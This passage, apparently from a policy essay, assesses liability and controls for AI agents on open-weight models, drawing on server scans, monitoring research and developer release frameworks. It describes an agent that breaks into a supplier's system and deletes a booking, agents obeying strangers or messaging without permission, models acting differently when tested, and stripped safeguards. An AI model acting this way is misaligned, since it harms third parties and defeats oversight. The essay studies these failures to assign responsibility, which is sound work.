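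*Agents of Chaos* does not measure how often such failures happen. The testers were looking for weaknesses and needed only one success to demonstrate each. The paper also does not show whether open-weight or closed models make safer agents, because the testers gave the two groups different tasks. Both kinds of model failed when the set-up let strangers issue commands.

The study does show that a deployer doesn't always control the open-weight model it uses. One agent used Kimi K2.5 through Moonshot's service, which repeatedly cut off the agent's answers on politically sensitive subjects with the message "unknown error". A host can evidently interrupt an agent that runs on open weights, as Anthropic could have interrupted the agent in the gym case. But the deployer didn't learn who had intervened or why, so it couldn't plan for the interruptions.

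### Model servers that anyone can use

Internet scans provide evidence on a much larger scale, though about a simpler control, restricting who can access the model. Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program that lets other software send requests to a model. It has no built-in login. The standard installation accepts requests only from the same machine, but another common installation method opens it to the wider network, and many tutorials show users how to do the same. If no firewall blocks them, strangers can use the model at the owner's expense and may be able to replace or delete it.

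In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), who had Chinese public research funding, searched the internet every day for a year for Ollama servers that answered without a login. By February 2026 they had found them at 152,137 addresses. The daily count was 10,473 on the first day and 16,059 on the last. More than a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, which suggests brief experiments or temporary cloud machines, but about a tenth appeared on 90 days or more.

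The owners of these servers rarely updated them. For each of five known security flaws, the researchers followed the addresses running a version older than the fix. Between 0.43% and 2.90% had upgraded by the end of the study, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. The true upgrade rate is probably somewhat higher, because a server that was updated and moved to a new address would count as disappeared. Even so, a version from 2024 was still the most common over the year.

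Tse and colleagues note that publishing a corrected model helps only if users adopt it. Given the Ollama study, a developer should not assume that many will. The flaws in that study were in the program that runs the models, not in the weights, but the same owners would have to install a corrected model.

*Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS (a security company's research team) and the scanning firm Censys, is more relevant to agents. It found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers over 293 days, and 48% of them advertised that they could call tools. A model's ability to call tools doesn't mean that anybody has connected one, so SentinelLABS may overstate the danger when it treats these servers as ready to act on other software. At least 201 servers, a tiny share, used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards, but the researchers could see only some of the instructions.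 Both companies sell security products and benefit when exposure looks alarming, although their server count is similar to the academic one.

An earlier scan suggests that the choice of software matters a great deal. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, found 320,102 public services running 15 kinds of software in April 2025. For most kinds, they then sent requests without a login to a random sample of the services.

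| Software | Services sampled | Share that answered without a login |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 384 | 80.5% |
| Gradio | 370 | 16.2% |
| llama.cpp | 353 | 10.2% |
| vLLM | 362 | 2.8% |
| Open WebUI | 381 | 0.5% |

The thirtyfold difference between Ollama and vLLM is unlikely to come only from how careful their users are. People who run vLLM may be more experienced on average, but Hou and colleagues attribute much of the difference to what each program exposes by default. A low figure can also mean that only the program's web page was public. *InferD* (2026), a paper on decoy servers for studying attacks, likewise describes exposure as a predictable result of software that assumes a trusted network and leaves the operator to isolate it. The cluster dashboard of Ray, another program for running models, has no login because its makers expect a firewall to protect it.

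A deployer that puts such a program online without a firewall is still careless, since the documentation lists what is missing. But the software's makers could prevent many of these cases by requiring a password before the program accepts outside connections. Few of the laws and bills on AI liability mention them. Most divide responsibility between the model's developer and the firm that runs the agent.

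None of these scans measures what share of firms protect their models. A scan for open Ollama servers can't detect servers behind a firewall or a login, so the researchers can count only the unprotected ones. They also count addresses, and one machine may use several. In the 2025 study, two addresses accounted for 6,206 of the services. Many of the owners are probably not businesses. The most common model in the Ollama study was a 271-megabyte file, far too small for demanding agent work.

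### OpenClaw installations and coding agents

An exposed agent is more dangerous than an exposed model, because it may already hold its owner's passwords and have access to email. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agents, cites reports that about 500,000 OpenClaw installations were reachable from the internet in late March 2026. More than 30,000 had material security risks, and attackers could take over at least 15,000 through known flaws. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, confirms that scans found some installations with no login, but neither paper gives a count.

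If both figures come from comparable scans, about 6% of the reachable installations had a known material risk. That would be a minority, but still a large number of installations. OpenClaw's designers meant it to run on a user's own device, but people exposed it by misconfiguring it, by moving it to the cloud, or on purpose.

Problems reported by users support the same conclusion. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted reported OpenClaw security failures by type. Access control failures, such as weak logins and agents exceeding their permissions, made up 35.3% of the weaknesses, while prompt injection and similar attacks made up 16.7%. One user who had connected OpenClaw to two chat services complained that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. These percentages are shares of the reported weaknesses, not of all installations, and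 people may be more likely to report a failure they can see.

The extensions that deployers install also add risk. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* cites a study of 31,132 "skills" (packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent), which found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. A badly written or malicious skill could undo sensible restrictions that a firm has placed on its agent. Small firms may lack the expertise to review every skill, but they can install fewer of them without it.

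Controls on coding agents look better. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) checked configurations that people had published for their coding agents and found a security exposure in 409 of them, or 15.4%. The most common, in 9.8%, was a connection to an outside tool without a fixed version, which lets the tool change without the user's knowledge. Smaller shares gave the agent broad permission to run commands or approved tools in advance. The scanner read only the files and did not test the agents, so it may have missed exposures, and people who publish their configurations may be more careful than others. Still, the results suggest that permissive settings are far from universal.

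All these findings are only indirect evidence about the logistics firm. A scan can detect whether strangers can get into a server, but not what the agent on it is allowed to do to other people's systems. Even with a perfect firewall and an up-to-date server, the firm's agent would still have broken into the supplier's booking system. The configurations of coding agents are the closest comparison because they include limits on what an agent is allowed to do, but few coding agents do tasks like booking loading slots.

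### Why monitoring is difficult

A login or a spending cap is fairly easy to specify, but monitoring is not. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) set out the difficulties in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for NIST, the American government's standards agency. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The paper collects expert views and published cases, so it explains why firms struggle with monitoring but doesn't measure how many do.

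Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds, which check whether a system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what wider effects it has. A firm that does one of these well can miss a problem that another would catch. If the logistics firm had monitored only whether its agent completed its tasks, it would have counted the break-in as a success, because the agent got the slot.

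Deployers still need to monitor an agent after testing it before release. A model may respond differently to the same input, and real users and websites create situations that the tests did not include. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in use. A business therefore learns less from a few problem-free trials of an agent than from similar trials of ordinary software.

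Once the agent is running, its records may be spread across several systems. The logistics firm's logs might contain the agent's requests, while the evidence that a request exploited a flaw is on the supplier's server. Workshop participants and the literature also described too few staff with the right skills and too little sharing of information about incidents and about the components of AI systems, as when model cards omit how a model was tested.

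Open weights make some controls easier to build, because a firm that runs a model on its own machines can record every request and answer, keep the exact version it used, and reproduce an incident afterwards. A customer of a closed model depends on the provider for part of that. But the provider may also monitor how the model is used, while a firm that runs open weights has to do all the monitoring itself.

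Even the basic standards for monitoring are unsettled. NIST (2026) lists among the open questions how often to monitor, whether the effort should depend on risk, and how to combine automatic checks with human ones. A court would find it hard to hold that a careful firm must review its logs daily rather than weekly. It would find it easier to call a firm careless for letting an agent act on strangers' websites and never checking what it does there.

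### Large firms, small firms and the limits of the evidence

These studies can't show whether large firms control their agents better than small ones. The scans identify addresses and hosting companies, not the size of the business behind them, and SentinelLABS could not classify the network of 16% to 19% of the servers. Xu and colleagues could link fewer than half of their addresses to a registered name. About 57% of the linked addresses belonged to cloud and hosting services, which large firms, small firms and hobbyists all rent.

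The AI Agent Index offers limited evidence about the companies that sell agents. The large AI developers published the most on safety, and Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Moonshot and the start-up Manus each had information in only one. Resources plausibly explain part of the difference, since a large company can employ people to run safety tests and write them up. But disclosure is a weak guide to performance, since OpenAI was among the companies that disclosed the most and was still slow to react to the early signs of the Hugging Face breach.

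The evidence does not support a clear comparison between open and closed models either. The index covers almost only agents on closed models and records what the agents' makers publish, while the scans cover mostly open-weight models and record what operators leave exposed. Any difference between their figures could come from the method, the operators or the software as easily as from the models. *Agents of Chaos* used both kinds of model under similar conditions, but with six agents and no common set of tasks.

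These studies also do not measure several of the controls that matter most in a lawsuit: how many firms test a model again after fine-tuning it, how often employees reject an action that an agent proposes, and how quickly firms respond when something goes wrong. Records from real incidents would be better evidence of these than a survey, because firms may overstate their own care, and a person who approves two hundred actions a day may not read them.

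The studies support treating some controls differently from others when judging whether a deployer was careful. Requiring a login, keeping the software current, isolating the agent and limiting its tools are established practice, and some deployers manage them with few resources. Many others don't, which is a reason to improve the software's defaults but a poor excuse for a business that connects an agent to email and payments. Continuous monitoring for unexpected behaviour is more demanding, and a small firm could fairly argue that even specialists disagree about how to do it.

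The logistics firm mainly needed the first kind of control. It did not need to know whether the model's safeguards were intact to limit what the agent could do on suppliers' websites, so it could have set those limits even in variant A.

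## Proposals for dividing duties among developers, hosts and deployers

Many deployers leave out basic controls, and some couldn't pay for the damage their agents cause, so a rule that relies on deployers alone will sometimes fail. Most proposals make the deployer responsible for how it sets up an agent. They differ more on the developer's duties after publishing the weights.

### Responsibility follows control

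Publishing a model's weights spreads control over it among several parties. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) argues that each party should answer for the decisions it makes. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, hosts for showing where a file came from and whether it is intact, deployers for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. Several parties can share responsibility for one incident, because each had a chance to prevent it.

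This gives each duty to somebody who can carry it out, since a developer can't restrict an agent it has never seen and the logistics firm can't train a new model. A developer can still act after release, as the security team does at Drupal, the open-source program for running websites that Buytaert founded. When somebody reports a flaw, the team keeps it private while preparing a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade. An open-weight developer could respond to a newly discovered weakness in much the same way, although the owners of exposed Ollama servers rarely installed updates.

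Buytaert also compares AI with driving. Governments set safety standards for cars, test people before they can drive, and license bars. In many American states, a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later causes harm. The bartender in such a case could see that the customer was drunk. A cloud service that watches a customer use a model for hacking is in a similar position, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't see its users.

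Buytaert counts releasing a model's weights as a decision the developer controls. Otherwise, assigning duties according to control could lighten a developer's duties when it gave up control by publishing the weights. He would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, though he expected one eventually.

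For a smaller harm like the supplier's, a court can identify the firm, and possibly the developer, as responsible by looking at who had control. It would need another basis for dividing the damages between them.

### Strict liability for whoever runs the model

A post on the forum LessWrong, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* (2026), proposes a simpler rule, under which anyone who deploys a model would be liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves, even if they had been careful. The rule would cover open-weight models, so a company that runs Kimi on its own hardware would be liable for what Kimi does, as would a private person who runs a DeepSeek model at home.

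Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. The logistics firm's agent found a flaw and exploited it to get a slot, so a court would probably treat the firm as having broken in deliberately. The supplier could then meet the intent requirement in American hacking law even though nobody at the firm intended the break-in.

The best argument for this rule is that a party that must pay regardless of fault has a reason to prevent harm, whereas one that pays only for carelessness can spend its money on paperwork that makes it look careful. One commenter adds that strict liability, unlike negligence law, would not discourage firms from studying risks, so the firm in variant A would gain nothing by not testing its fine-tuned model.

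Other commenters object to applying the proposal to criminal law. They argue that if a dog bites someone, the owner should pay the medical bills, but prosecuting the owner for biting would be absurd. The reply is that an AI agent is more like an employee than a dog. That comparison does little to justify criminal liability, because according to another commenter, American prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single offence by a junior employee. The rule seems easier to defend if it covers only compensation.

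Even then, the proposal has two weaknesses. A deployer can run its agent through a company with almost no assets, which would leave a victim with little money despite a good claim. It is also unclear who counts as the deployer when a cloud service runs an open-weight model for a business that built the agent. The examples in *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* seem to make the service liable if it runs the model itself, but the business liable if it only rents the machine from the service. The logistics firm might then shift its liability to the cloud service by changing its contract, even though the firm would still choose the agent's tools.

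### Developers and the irreversible decision

The developer has no duties under that rule if somebody else runs its model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) instead propose duties for developers before release. Because open weights have "no undo button", they want developers to publish a model only with credible evidence that its risks can be managed, and to use more restricted forms of release for more dangerous models. They add that without common standards, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

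Özcan and colleagues discuss release rather than compensation, but their reasoning also supports making the developer liable. Publishing the weights is the last decision that affects every copy, and the people it puts at risk have no say in it. Whoever makes such a decision should arguably pay for the harm it causes. Some of the American model bills follow this reasoning. The argument is most convincing for catastrophes, which no later payment can put right, and less so for the supplier's loss, which the firm could have prevented on the day.

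Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, objects that restricting open models may move the risk somewhere less visible. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, open weights are one of the few ways to get a capable model without depending on a foreign provider. Gomes expects that if open weights became unavailable, people would turn to informal channels and less supervised providers. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Model weights are much easier to smuggle than chips because they are files.

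Gomes would rather build checks into the hardware that runs the models, and would hold those who deploy models with the safeguards removed responsible under product liability. He concedes that liability does little about people who misuse a model for noncommercial purposes. Hardware checks would also leave a gap for years, because existing chips lack them.

Developer liability differs from a restriction on release because a developer confident in its model can still publish it. The more developers expect liability to cost them, the closer it comes to a restriction.

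### Fifteen measures, divided by role

Srikumar and colleagues list fifteen measures for preventing, detecting and responding to harm, and name one or more lead parties for each rather than choosing a single responsible party. Developers lead or share the lead on twelve measures, application builders on six, hosts on five, and those who modify models on one. Other parties have supporting roles.

Sharing duties this way means that if one party's safeguard fails, another's may still catch the problem. For example, to stop people from making sexual images of someone without consent, a developer can screen the training data, a modifier can add filters, a host can remove models made to produce such images, and an application builder can let users report abuse.

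This division of duties is weakest on modifiers. Their only lead duty, which they share with application builders, is to adopt safety measures suited to the particular use. Yet in all three variants of the logistics example, modification removed the safeguards. Modifiers also have a supporting role in safety testing, and Srikumar and colleagues suggest that policymakers may need to look at them more closely as this part of the industry matures.

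They also acknowledge that reviewing every model's documents before upload could turn a host from a neutral platform into a publisher, with more legal exposure. A host can suspend uploaders' accounts, but it has less control over people who download models. The list is voluntary, and it gives a victim no claim against a party that ignores its assigned duties.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

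The framework by Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI goes further into how a developer should decide whether to publish. Tse and colleagues ask it to consider four things together:

- where people will run the model
- who might misuse it
- what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights
- how much harm society could absorb

They distinguish ordinary users from skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users, as the stranger does in variant C. The developer therefore can't assume a difficult modification will stay rare.

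The answer places a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for stripped or maliciously retrained versions | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reported problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and hosts | Releases in stages, to approved users, or through its own service while it evaluates the weights |
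| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example on biological threats or hacking | Suspends or postpones release and evaluates the model again |

The green zone's condition is strict because Tse and colleagues would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Its developer can't rely on refusals that an attacker can remove. They would also require the most intensive tests and an outside audit for a model that surpasses the best closed ones, but only a simplified evaluation for one far below them.

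Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. After vetted security partners tested the model, Z.AI gave more people access through its own service, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Each stage lets the developer find problems while it can still change the model, so staging is useful only if the developer is prepared to stop the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can offer only a response by the wider ecosystem.

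Tse and colleagues want hosts and deployers to take over identity checks and the monitoring of use from the developer after a model is released. Modifiers, hosts and deployers would each need internal procedures suited to their role, because the developer's procedures don't cover them. The framework is much less specific about these procedures than about the developer's tests, so the logistics firm would learn that it needs procedures but not which ones.

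Tse and colleagues admit that it is "not yet settled" who is liable when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes. They hope that transparency and outside oversight will help. These can help investigators find out what went wrong, but they don't compensate anyone. The framework offers even less guidance on variants A and B, because the admission covers only harmful purposes and the firm had none.

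It also leaves loss of control out of the risks it identifies, because Tse and colleagues find no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. They may be right about how often agents misbehave, since OpenAI's closed models misbehaved in the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI could stop its agents once it understood what was happening, so there is reason to expect worse consequences when the developer can't.

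Z.AI publishes open-weight models itself, and the framework lets a developer classify its own model without setting numerical limits on what is "broadly acceptable". The reliability of the zones therefore depends on the developer that applies them. An outside auditor or regulator could apply the same zones more credibly.

### China's framework and DeepSeek's release levels

In China, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, similarly calls for distinct responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users. It has separate guidelines for developing models and for building, operating and using applications, and an appendix on agents. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already described a Chinese standards roadmap as showing growing concern about the abuse of open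 models.

TC260 says the safeguards of closed models are opaque and hard for outsiders and users to check or adjust. It says anyone can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards of an open model, and nobody can repair every copy. The committee also describes agents that break rules and attack other systems while pursuing a legitimate task, which is almost exactly what happens to the supplier. It lists such rule-breaking both as a flaw of models and as a risk of their applications, which fits the view that developer and deployer each have something to fix.

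According to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster 央视新闻, companies bear the main responsibility and must build safety into every step from design to retirement. The government sets rules and standards, and industry bodies share information about incidents. "Companies" covers both AI developers and companies that apply AI, so this doesn't settle how the two should divide a loss.

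The document is guidance, not binding law, but in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng expects regulators to use it as a yardstick. The interviewer notes that the document also prohibits certain acts when people download and use open-source models. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to tell users which risks and security duties come with a download. Such a notice could have warned the logistics firm about fine-tuning.

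DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published its release policy on 3 December 2026. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the policy's three levels. At the first level, DeepSeek may publish a model if it assesses the risk as below that of the strongest open-weight model in a reference group. At the second, the risk matches or exceeds that model's but stays below that of a group of frontier models, and DeepSeek's model must meet extra conditions. At the third, DeepSeek won't publish the weights unless it has documented a sufficient margin of safety.

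Comparing a new model with existing ones is practical, but the standard can drift. Each second-level release may become the strongest open-weight model, making it easier for the next one to qualify for the first level. Tse and colleagues recognise this danger and want developers to check periodically whether many small increases have added up to a large one. DeepSeek also supervises its policy internally, through a committee of at least seven people from its own departments. But the company commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro model independently, and 程 reports that Concordia published the results in November.

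### What deployers would have to do

The proposals are more specific about developers' duties than deployers', but a firm that runs an agent can still compile a usable list of its duties by combining them.

| Duty | Who proposes it | Likely effect in the logistics example |
|---|---|---|
| Test again after changing the model or its tools | Tse and colleagues, for developers; Srikumar and colleagues, as a supporting duty for modifiers and builders | Could reveal the damage in variant A |
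| Limit the agent's permissions | Buytaert | Could prevent the break-in in every variant |
| Keep logs | Buytaert | Would help to explain the break-in but not prevent it |
| Require human approval, and make actions reversible | Buytaert | Could prevent the deletion if the employee understood the request |
| Monitor use and accept reports of incidents | Srikumar and colleagues | Could shorten the harm or prevent a repeat |
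| Carry insurance | A commenter on LessWrong | Would pay the supplier if the policy covers its loss |

Tse and colleagues propose repeating the affected tests whenever the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release changes materially. Their proposal is aimed at developers, but a firm that fine-tunes a model or gives it a payment account makes the same kinds of change. In variant C the firm doesn't change the model, so a duty to test only after changes would not cover the stripped copy. A sensible rule would also require testing any model from an unfamiliar source.

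Limited permissions should probably come first, because they work whether or not the safeguards are intact. In Buytaert's example, an agent proposes to delete an article, and the publishing system, not the model, determines whether the agent may delete it and whether anyone can restore it. A deployer has less control over whether an action can be undone when its agent acts on somebody else's system. For example, the logistics firm couldn't restore the booking its agent had deleted at the supplier.

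Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems unless the agent shows its method as well as the result. An employee who sees "book slot for 7 a.m." will approve it, even if the agent plans to get the slot by deleting another customer's booking. Srikumar and colleagues also warn that safety measures for a particular use can strain small organisations, and that nobody can anticipate every misuse. Both are reasons to concentrate safety measures on agents that can affect other people's property.

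### What each division of duties costs

An invented example shows why it matters who has to act. Suppose a deployer's agent has a 2% chance of causing other people a $10 million loss while it is in use. The expected loss is

0.02 × $10,000,000 = $200,000.

The deployer can spend $20,000 on a control that cuts the risk by 80%. The developer can spend $5,000 per deployer on a measure that halves the risk.

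| Measures taken | Cost of measures | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Developer's measure only | $5,000 | $100,000 | $105,000 |
| Deployer's control only | $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Both | $25,000 | $20,000 | $45,000 |

If the law could put a duty on only one party, that duty should fall on the deployer, as in the LessWrong proposal. But the total cost is lowest when both parties act. If the law makes one party responsible for everything and the other then does nothing, the total is $15,000 higher per deployer.

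The last row assumes that the two measures work independently, leaving a risk of 2% × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2%, but they may not. If the developer's measure only prevents accidents that the deployer's control would have stopped, the two together cost $65,000, more than the control alone. With the control in place, the developer's measure is worth its $5,000 only if it removes more than an eighth of the remaining $40,000.

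The developer's cost per deployer also depends on how many deployers there are. Testing and retraining a model might cost $5 million regardless of how many firms use it. That is $5,000 per deployer if there are 1,000 deployers, but $50,000 if there are 100, which is more than the $20,000 the measure would save once the control is in place. Expensive duties for developers therefore make more sense for widely used models.

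Now suppose that the deployer is legally responsible for the whole loss but has assets of only $30,000. It can't pay more than it owns, so its expected payment without the control is 2% of $30,000, or $600. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $20,000 on the control. Under strict liability, the control pays for itself only if the firm has assets of at least about $1.25 million, because it reduces the chance of losing them by 1.6 percentage points. Many small businesses that could build an agent own less. A conscientious owner may still buy the control for reasons other than the threat of a lawsuit.

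### Joint liability, insurance and open release

Changing who pays changes which measures the parties have a reason to take. For the deployer with $30,000, the likely results are as follows.

| Rule | Deployer buys its control | Developer takes its measure | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deployer is liable | No | No | $200,000 |
| A solvent developer is jointly and severally liable | No | Yes | $105,000 |
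| The deployer must be fully insured | Yes | No | $60,000 |
| The deployer must be fully insured, and the developer bears more than a quarter of the loss | Yes | Yes | $45,000 |

Joint and several liability gives the developer a strong reason to act, because the developer would have to pay whatever the deployer can't. Taking its own precaution cuts that expected payment from about $199,000 to about $100,000. This assumes that the developer is liable at all. Under negligence, a developer that took every reasonable precaution might owe nothing.

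The developer would also benefit from paying for the deployer's control, which costs $20,000 and would save the developer a further $80,000 or so. A closed-model developer can make the control a condition of access, but an open-weight developer can only recommend it.

Joint liability would therefore cost open-weight developers much more than closed ones. If 1,000 such deployers use a free model, its developer would expect to pay victims about $100 million, even after taking its own measure. A closed developer that enforced the control would expect to pay about $20 million and could recover it from customers. Many open-weight developers would stop publishing capable models, and universities and small companies would probably stop first. Buytaert fears that rules that only the largest laboratories can satisfy would protect those laboratories from competition. Supporters of joint liability can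 answer that the $100 million is real damage that victims would otherwise bear. That is a good argument for compensating victims, but joint liability would still give the party that could prevent most of the damage no reason to do so.

Compulsory insurance would give the deployer a direct financial reason to adopt the control. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* suggests requiring it for AI companies, as with cars. Ignoring overheads and profit, an insurer would charge the deployer $200,000 without the control and $40,000 with it, so spending $20,000 on the control would cut the premium by $160,000. A firm with $30,000 would have to pay for the control and the premium out of what the agent earns. If the agent can't earn that much, the firm won't run it. This is harsh on the firm but reasonable, since the agent would otherwise cost other people more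 than it brings in.

Insurance for deployers doesn't by itself give the developer a reason to act. Insurers could offer discounts for well-tested models, because the developer's $5,000 measure would cut the premium from $40,000 to $20,000. They could also recover part of their payouts from a developer at fault. The measure prevents $20,000 of expected loss, so a developer that bears more than a quarter of the loss would save more than it spends.

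Real premiums would be higher, at least at first. Insurers have few past claims for estimating the risk, and they would have to check that a deployer uses its controls. A flaw in one popular model could also harm the customers of many insured firms at once. Tse and colleagues warn about such correlated failures when a few models underlie many applications. Insurers might respond by capping payouts, which would leave victims in the worst cases without full compensation.

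An insurance requirement would also be hard to enforce consistently. Unlike cars, downloaded models don't have to be registered. A cloud service could ask business customers for proof of insurance before they connect an agent to the internet. But a firm that runs the model on its own machines without insurance might be discovered only after an accident, and criminals wouldn't buy insurance at all.

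Compulsory insurance would hinder open release less than joint liability, though, because it charges people for using a model in risky ways and not for publishing it. Researchers could still download the weights and study them offline without insurance. The burden would fall on hobbyists and small firms whose agents act on other people's systems. A legislature could reduce it by exempting agents that only read public information or that need a person's approval before they change anything outside their owner's systems. The logistics firm's agent would not be exempt, so the firm would need a policy large enough to pay the supplier.
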